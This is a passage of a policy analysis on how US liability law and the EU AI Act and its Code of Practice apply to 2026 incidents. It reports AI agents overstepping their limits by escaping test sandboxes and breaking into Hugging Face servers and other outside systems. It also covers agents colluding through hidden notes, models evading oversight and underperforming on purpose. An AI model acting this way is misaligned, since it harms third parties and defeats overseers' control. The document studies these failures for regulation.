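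Hugging Face's own losses would support a more ordinary claim, in negligence or for interference with its property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected an interference claim over unwanted emails because they did not damage Intel's computers or impair how they worked. Hugging Face would have a much stronger case because the attack ran code on dozens of its servers, which staff then had to clean. It would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. In a negligence case, it would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the June alarm would be an obvious first piece of evidence.

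### Liability proposals

Some legislators want to make such cases easier to win. On 7 October 2026, the day Senator Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat released a draft bill to help people harmed by AI systems sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act also has a liability rule for developers.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published a model bill in July that would impose strict liability, making developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would fall well short. But the bill would let victims add up harm over 12 months, so a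 long run of break-ins could eventually qualify. SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident.

A companion product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute defines a frontier model as one that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if it operated without meaningful human control. A model that can find unknown software flaws and break into real companies might well qualify, however much computing power its developer used.

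### What liability adds to testing

Testers can only look for failures they have thought of, but a court can also judge how a company responded to a failure nobody predicted. For example, it could consider whether OpenAI responded sensibly when staff found that agents had turned a software service into a message board. Liability also applies at every stage of a model's life, including the testing period, which release rules don't cover. Bonta summarized the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

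Lawsuits can also uncover facts. METR's reviewers had only a few days and saw only what OpenAI chose to show them. But a plaintiff whose case gets past the early stages can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, including the people who decided in June that the run could continue.

Liability works only if victims know who harmed them. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered could not have sued anyone until Anthropic told them. Liability can also discourage companies from telling victims. Much of California's case against OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, which gives other companies a reason to stay silent. A strong duty to report incidents would counter this by making silence illegal, which is another reason the injury requirement in SB 53 is a mistake.

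Liability is also least effective for the worst outcomes. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Insurance might not cover the rest. The nonprofits' complaint cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Testing, or a power to stop a model, is much more useful in such cases because it can prevent the harm.

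Test results can also make liability work better. If an evaluator had warned OpenAI in June that its agents could leave their sandbox, Bonta could have proved much more easily that the attack was foreseeable. A good result would help the developer. It might help too much if a court accepted a certificate for the ordinary model as evidence that the company had been careful with copies whose safeguards it had reduced.

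## What EU law requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts binding safety duties on companies that offer the most capable AI models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

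The Commission can now demand access to a model's weights, restrict the model or fine its developer. No American agency can do as much under a law written for AI. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act also exempts research that takes place before release, so it may not cover many escapes during testing. Most of the detailed rules are in the Code of Practice, which companies can decline to sign.

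### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many tasks. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act also uses training compute. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU threshold but far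 below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their use of computing power in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model well before its training ends. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

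The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply could therefore face the strictest rules, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

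The threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover too many models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise it without new legislation. If it doesn't, its staff will have to divide their attention among many models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

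### Four duties and a code

Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

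None of these duties mentions agents, sandboxes or shutdown. The duty to reduce risks from development could plausibly include building a sound test environment. The cybersecurity duty fits containment less well because it concerns attacks on the model rather than harm the model might do to outsiders.

The details are in the Code. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

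Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike California's law, this definition does not require deaths or injuries. A systemic risk must still be able to affect the EU market significantly and spread widely, so a break-in at one company might not qualify. But the Act sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so the Commission would have more room than California to argue that it does.

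The chapter also lists features that can make a model riskier, such as the ability to recognise a test or evade oversight, and a tendency to collude with other models. The drafters finished a year before the breach, but "collusion" fairly describes what happened on OpenAI's message boards.

A signatory must work out how each risk could come about, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and say what safeguards each level would need. For loss of control, one level might be the ability to exploit a known flaw in a sandbox, and the next might be the ability to find an unknown one. The signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail or are switched off.

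The company sets the levels and judges its own model against them, so a lenient company could easily pass. It must send a detailed justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Officials can challenge that justification, but the company's staff know the model best.

### Tests and outside testers

Signatories must test their models with methods that bring out the models' full capabilities. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to its chain of thought where appropriate. They should give the model the tools it would have in real use and guard against it underperforming on purpose. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days of testing for most risks. Some of the testing must be open-ended, which is sensible because it can reveal behaviour that few people would have thought to test for, such as agents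 leaving each other notes on a software service.

These rules should make tests more informative, but they also make them more dangerous, as the July breach showed. The Code's instruction to consider the risks of giving testers this kind of access covers the security of the model, but not the safety of anyone the model might attack.

The Act does not require outside testers, as CSIS points out, but the Code does. A company can go without them if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, though a company that offers poor terms will find fewer testers.

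An outside tester must not depend on the company for money or management, and the company must not control the tester's conclusions. The company must also give the tester enough information, time and computing power. After release, it must give further outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. Requiring companies to invite outsiders also eases METR's worry that criticism would discourage companies from inviting them.

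### Security measures

The Code's security measures mostly protect model weights from theft. Signatories must keep a register of every copy, encrypt the weights in storage and limit who can access them. The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. Alongside background checks on staff, it lists "sandboxes around models" to reduce the risk that a model copies itself outside the company's systems. Signatories must also install intrusion detection on all their networks and have a team to respond to alerts.

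In these respects the Code comes closer to a containment standard than any of the American state laws. But its security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft. A company whose agents attacked outsiders without moving their weights, as OpenAI's did in July, could argue that its sandbox met the Code's requirements.

The Commission would then have to rely on the company's duty to reduce the risk of loss of control, which leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the company. The Code suggests monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and using tools that track incidents among agents, but only as examples.

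### When a company must reassess

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gains new tools. After release, it must update its assessment if its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, for example because it has trained the model further, given it more tools or put it to a new use. It must normally send the AI Office an update on its most capable models every six months.

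An accident or near miss can also trigger a reassessment of a model, even if it involved a different model with similar abilities. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June could have counted as a near miss. If so, OpenAI would have had to consider what the incident meant for any similar models already on sale.

### Reporting incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into fixed deadlines, which start when a company learns that its model was involved.

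| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that analyzes the cause.

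If these deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 24 July, five days after linking its agents to the attack. SB 53 probably did not require it to report the breach. The Code does not, however, require a company to warn the victim.

The law firm Latham & Watkins criticised the Code for leaving the reporting criteria unclear. On the German wiki, for example, OpenAI's agents made thousands of unwanted edits, but anyone could edit the site, so this might not amount to a "serious cybersecurity breach". OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission, but a company that wanted to stay quiet could have argued that it did not have to report it.

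### What signing changes

The companies that had signed the Code by 1 August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The same rule applies to the documentation duties that Article 53 places on all general-purpose models. But a company that doesn't sign isn't bound by the Code's more specific commitments. It could argue that internal testing is enough, since only the Code requires outside testers, and that reporting after three weeks is not an "undue" delay.

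Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, until an official European standard replaces it. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to work closely with companies in the first year, especially signatories, to help them follow the rules. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no legal presumption of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed the Code and still breached the Act, although it would look odd to punish a company that had followed a document the Commission had endorsed.

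### From a question to a fine

The Commission can start by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act, which lets it demand a developer's safety documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. The Commission sent the first requests in the autumn of 2026, reportedly to OpenAI and Anthropic among others (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

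If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel can raise an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, and it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. The panel's experts may notice a problem before officials do, but the Commission does not have to act on their alerts.

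The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model. They can have as much access as the developer's own employees and can require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing, whereas METR had no comparable access or powers at OpenAI.

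The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could count against some of the most experienced people, because evaluators have mostly had to negotiate access with the companies.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that ignores the request can face a fine. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

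Under this article, the Commission must evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk. Strangely, it can request that the developer withdraw the model altogether without that step, as long as it considers this "necessary and appropriate". In practice it would probably evaluate the model first anyway, because a court would want to know why a milder measure was not enough.

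Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission normally has to act within five years of the conduct.

This process is far too slow to stop an escape like the one in July, which was over within days. In urgent cases, the new procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, the Commission must have preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

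The Commission's power to order interim measures is the closest European equivalent to the emergency orders in the American bills. But Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power through procedural rules. Keeping a model off the market also does not stop its developer from using it internally.

### Why this is not a licence

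None of these steps requires official approval before release. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 June 2027. Under the Code, it must have settled its general safety plan at least two weeks earlier, and its report on the model is due on the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report that day and the full one within 15 working days, by 22 June. Officials might therefore not see the full report until customers had been using the model for three weeks.

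The Act requires an independent body to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric identification systems, before they go on sale, which is similar to licensing them. European lawmakers chose not to require this for general-purpose models. Their approach avoids licensing delays but offers little protection against a dangerous model whose weights the developer publishes.

Under the Code, each signatory decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable and promises not to proceed if it isn't. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would leave that decision to the government. The Commission can overrule a company's decision only after finding out about it, though the threat of a large fine should make companies more careful.

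### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the four duties or the 10²⁵ threshold. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not roll back anything already in force, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

It did remove the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have extended the Code to companies that had refused to sign. Another clause still lets the Commission write common rules for the Article 55 duties if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. This could be the quickest way to a binding European rule on containment, because it would not need a new law. However, the clause refers to a deadline of 2 August 2025, and the Commission had accepted the Code as adequate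 by then. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission can no longer use the clause.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. But they have no right to enter an office or data centre in the United States, where they would most want to look after a breach like the one in July.

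### Proposals to go further

The Commission has so far responded to the 2026 incidents mainly by using its existing powers. As of early December 2026, the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states do not appear to have formally proposed any new legislation on containing agents.

When the Commission published the safety chapter in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting asked for several improvements, including regular updates, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect at once in rare cases. They did not propose specific rules for escaped agents because they were writing a year before the breach. An emergency update could add such rules, for example by requiring companies to isolate agents from each other and keep monitoring on during tests.

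They also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which the AI Office opened in November 2025. The channel could be especially useful for containment, because an employee may know that a monitor is off long before any official asks. They also wanted a team to follow frontier AI developments, because AI Office staff had too many urgent deadlines to do so.

Their largest request was for staff, since the right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without people who know what to look for. They backed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, and urged the Commission to hire faster and pay technical experts more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The Omnibus now requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but sets no figure and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

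## Whether EU law covers escapes during testing

The AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and most of the 2026 containment failures happened during training or testing. The European Commission is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies to requests for information.

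The Commission has a reasonable case over models that were already on sale in Europe, but a much weaker one over the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### From incident reports to possible proceedings

OpenAI told the Commission about some incidents but not others. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report on the German wiki that its agents had taken over. It did not report an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes Ruby code. Soares (2026) says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required OpenAI to report it.

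The Commission sent its requests for information in two rounds, which is why press accounts date them to either August or October. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first round to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. Euractiv, which interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported that the questions to these companies concerned copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security.

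Virkkunen's speeches fit Euractiv's account. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin reported. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She had named the same subjects to Euractiv in August, so both speeches were probably about the August round of requests.

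Virkkunen had told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about stopping people or AI from stealing a model, although the question about environments that models cannot break out of sounds like a direct response to the summer's escapes. A company could answer that question by saying that its model can't copy itself to another server, without saying what its agents can do to other people's servers.

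It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August security questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission had been in talks with both companies since at least 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The October round of requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and dealt with the escapes directly. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article of 14 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel has contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. The requests therefore probably went out between 9 and 14 October.

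The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. The list is useful because panel members had warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported. Knowing whether the EU was affected would help the Commission establish jurisdiction.

### What the exemption covers

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. Selling access to a model counts, and so does a company releasing the weights for free. Putting an AI system into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or using it oneself, in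 the EU and for its intended purpose.

Read literally, the Act never covered OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI had not supplied it to anyone in Europe and did not plan to, and the attack began during a test. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped.

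The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Developers should find out how well a model can hack before selling it, and punishing them for what their tests reveal would discourage testing. The Act's preamble says the law should respect scientific freedom and not undermine research.

The companies could also argue that a fine needs a clear legal basis. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it would assess each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law to cover these risks, but the companies' lawyers could still cite his remark in their defence.

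### Internal use and a model's whole life

The Commission has given several reasons why the Act might apply. In September, for example, it told MLex that using a model internally, including in the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing the model on the market.

Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, gives this some support. It exempts a company from the duties when the company uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's staff used the prototype for research, and the Commission could argue that this was essential to OpenAI's products. But the recital also exempts models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping", which fits the prototype well. The relevant market is also the European one, and an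 engineer who uses a model in San Francisco is not supplying it to anybody in Europe. The Commission would have a better argument if staff in an EU office had used the prototype.

Later in September, the Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. Several parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and a developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold, even if its release is months away. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

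All this can be reconciled with the exemption. A developer that wants to sell a model in Europe must assess the risks that arose during its development, and once the model is on sale, the Commission can check whether it did. On this reading, a developer has no such duty for a model it never releases. OpenAI's clarification that it had not meant to release the prototype could therefore be worth a great deal of money.

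### Whether an escape ends the exemption

An unnamed Commission official took a narrower view in October, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected some of its EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

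This is hard to reconcile with what the Commission had told Soares three weeks earlier. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, they apply whether or not a model escapes. The Act's text does not clearly support the official's theory either. It uses effects on the EU market to define systemic risk, but a company comes under the rules by supplying a model, and nobody supplied the prototype to Hugging Face.

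Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute relies more on the Act's purpose. He told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. EU judges give weight to a law's purpose and usually read exceptions narrowly. That supports Uuk's argument, but even a narrow reading has to fit the exception's wording, which covers "any" testing before a model goes on the market.

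Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, and product law generally assumes that a manufacturer decides when its product leaves the building. He compares the problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which gives manufacturers a possible defence if a product left their control without their consent. For AI, he asks whether it should be enough for a company to say that it didn't want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The Act leaves this open, but the second approach is better policy, because no developer wants its agents to break into another company and so any developer could meet the first test.

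The exemption's one explicit limit is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The July attack took place in the real world, but OpenAI had not set out to test anything there. Anthropic's tests fit the definition slightly better because the internet connection was open from the start, though only by mistake. The German wiki case may fit best, because OpenAI had deliberately let those agents use the live web and would struggle to call the whole exercise a simulation. It could still argue that it was testing a model's skills rather than a finished system for its intended purpose.

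### Models already on sale

The Commission doesn't need to win any of these arguments for a model that was already on the European market. The exemption covers activity "prior to" release, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied roughly 5% of the about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, or around 35 agents. The duties attach to the model, and removing a filter does not create a new model. This would answer an objection from OpenAI that the copies under test had reduced safeguards and were not the product it sold.

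Dates matter more in Anthropic's case. Mythos 5 reached customers only in June, but the earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July took place in April. The Commission would therefore need to establish which model was running in each test and whether it was on sale in Europe by then. In September, officials declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

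People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If they meant the prototype's risk assessment, the Commission would first have to overcome the exemption. But it could make a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that proved willing to join an attack. OpenAI's staff also knew by late June that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for Sol had considered that agents might do either of these things, and whether OpenAI revised it afterwards. The breach would then be evidence that OpenAI had assessed a product badly, and it would matter little that the evidence came from a test.

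### Whether the breach was a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results.

| Result | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No known case |
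| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents took personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable; agents ran code on 41 servers |

Data protection is the most promising of these for the Commission, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. The agents collected credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face. If any of it identified people in the EU, OpenAI may have obtained personal data without a lawful basis. The October question about effects on the EU could help settle whether it did. Damage to property is less convincing, because the definition requires serious harm and, although the servers needed cleaning, nobody has reported that they were destroyed.

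OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report, and a break-in on this scale surely qualifies. If the Act applied, OpenAI therefore probably had to report the breach, and it would have been unwise to rely on the narrower wording of Article 3(49). If the exemption applies, however, OpenAI had no duty to report what the prototype did.

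OpenAI could notify the Commission without conceding that it had to. Hennis (2026) makes this argument in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* about the German wiki incident, in which nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the agents mostly filled a dormant site with chatter. Under the Code, a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company can report a doubtful case without weakening its defence. Hennis also notes that the Code suggests monitoring public forums for signs of how a model is being used. Such monitoring might have revealed the 15,000 strange edits to the site.

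The RubyGems case could be easier to prosecute than the breach, because OpenAI apparently reported nothing. But the Commission would still have to show that the case met the definition of a serious incident, and an interaction with a code library may be no more serious than the wiki case.

### What a decision or ruling would settle

Opening proceedings would start the formal process that can end in a fine, and the companies could see the Commission's file during that process, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It would not settle whether the exemption applies. A final decision would bind only the company it was addressed to, though other developers would study the reasoning closely. Google would have particular reason to, since it disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a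 cybersecurity test.

A company could challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Only a judgment would give an authoritative reading of Article 2(8), and that could take years. But if the Commission based its case on GPT-5.6 Sol, a court could uphold the decision without ruling on unreleased models. There might also be no judgment if a company offered commitments and the Commission made them binding.

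Both companies also have a defence based on timing. The Act's article on fines began to apply on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and all the break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed by then. EU courts do not normally allow a penalty that was unavailable when the conduct took place. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on later conduct, such as whether OpenAI updated its risk assessments in August or continued to leave the RubyGems incident unreported. It would also have to show that a company had acted intentionally or negligently. For OpenAI, it could cite the June alarm as evidence of what staff knew before the breach.

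Lawyers and officials also disagree about how much the Commission could achieve by winning. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that its powers ultimately amount to fines. Their positions are closer than they seem, because the Act lets the Commission request a withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses. But a prototype that was never on sale can't be withdrawn. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and is now using another. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such safeguards would do more than a recall to prevent another breach.

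### How an amendment could close the gap

If the exemption does apply, Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating. He argues that the risk "materializes with technological availability", meaning it begins as soon as the model exists, not only once the public can use it.

Legislators could end the exemption when an agent reaches an outside system. This would write the unnamed official's theory into law and keep ordinary research exempt. But a developer's duty to build a sound sandbox would then begin only after the sandbox had failed.

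A better amendment would end the exemption for models above the computing threshold as soon as training begins, at least for the duties to assess risk, secure the model and report incidents. The paperwork that matters mainly to customers could wait until release. Most universities and small companies never train a model that large, so they would keep the exemption. The largest developers already have to track when a model crosses the threshold, so they would know when the duties applied.

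The definition of a serious incident also needs to cover unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, but only above some minimum level of seriousness. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 cases of AI out of control in July alone, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti*. If companies had to report every minor case, the AI Office could easily miss another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

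Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants clearer rules with enforcement and fines that deter violations, though he believes the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs. Only the Commission can formally propose amending the Act, and in September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". The Commission also has a tactical reason to wait, because if it proposed extending the Act to testing while pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic over tests, both companies would cite the proposal as proof that the current law doesn't cover those tests.

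## Whether testing before release can catch containment risks

Most of the bills on testing assume that testers can predict a model's later behaviour from its behaviour in a test. For containment, whether this holds depends on when the test takes place, how rare the dangerous behaviour is, whether the model can tell it is being tested, and how many copies will run together. The evidence improved a lot in autumn 2026, partly because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a failure in its own testing.

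### Timing

A check at release comes too late for most of the 2026 failures. OpenAI's failures happened during training in May and during a test in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three break-ins that also happened during tests. A duty to test before release would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

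Lawmakers can address this by requiring a test before internal deployment, as the SAFE AI Act would. Some companies already do something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review before the company starts using a model internally. Outsiders can also examine internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

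METR's assessment period ended on 16 March. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes on an internal software service. METR could hardly have predicted this, and the research model may not have existed in March. But any one-off assessment can miss behaviour that emerges after it ends, at whatever stage of a model's life the law requires it.

Testing at several points during training would help. OpenAI found that severe unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, so repeated tests might have shown the trend. The testers would have needed to run several agents together and look for messages between them, which few people would have thought to do before May.

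Testing earlier also can't remove the danger of testing, since somebody has to run each new model for the first time. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and in July it discovered that the model had used this access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI resumed most of its work only around the end of September, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests in real time. If a law required a government test before release, a pause like this would mean that new models had to wait about two months or be released untested.

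Release is still a sensible time to run one of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was a commercial product. A released model may also run millions of times in settings its developer has never seen.

### Rare behaviour

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox on each run, a tester who does 1,000 independent runs has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no escapes. Over a million runs after release, the developer should expect about 100.

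| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Expected cases in a million real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

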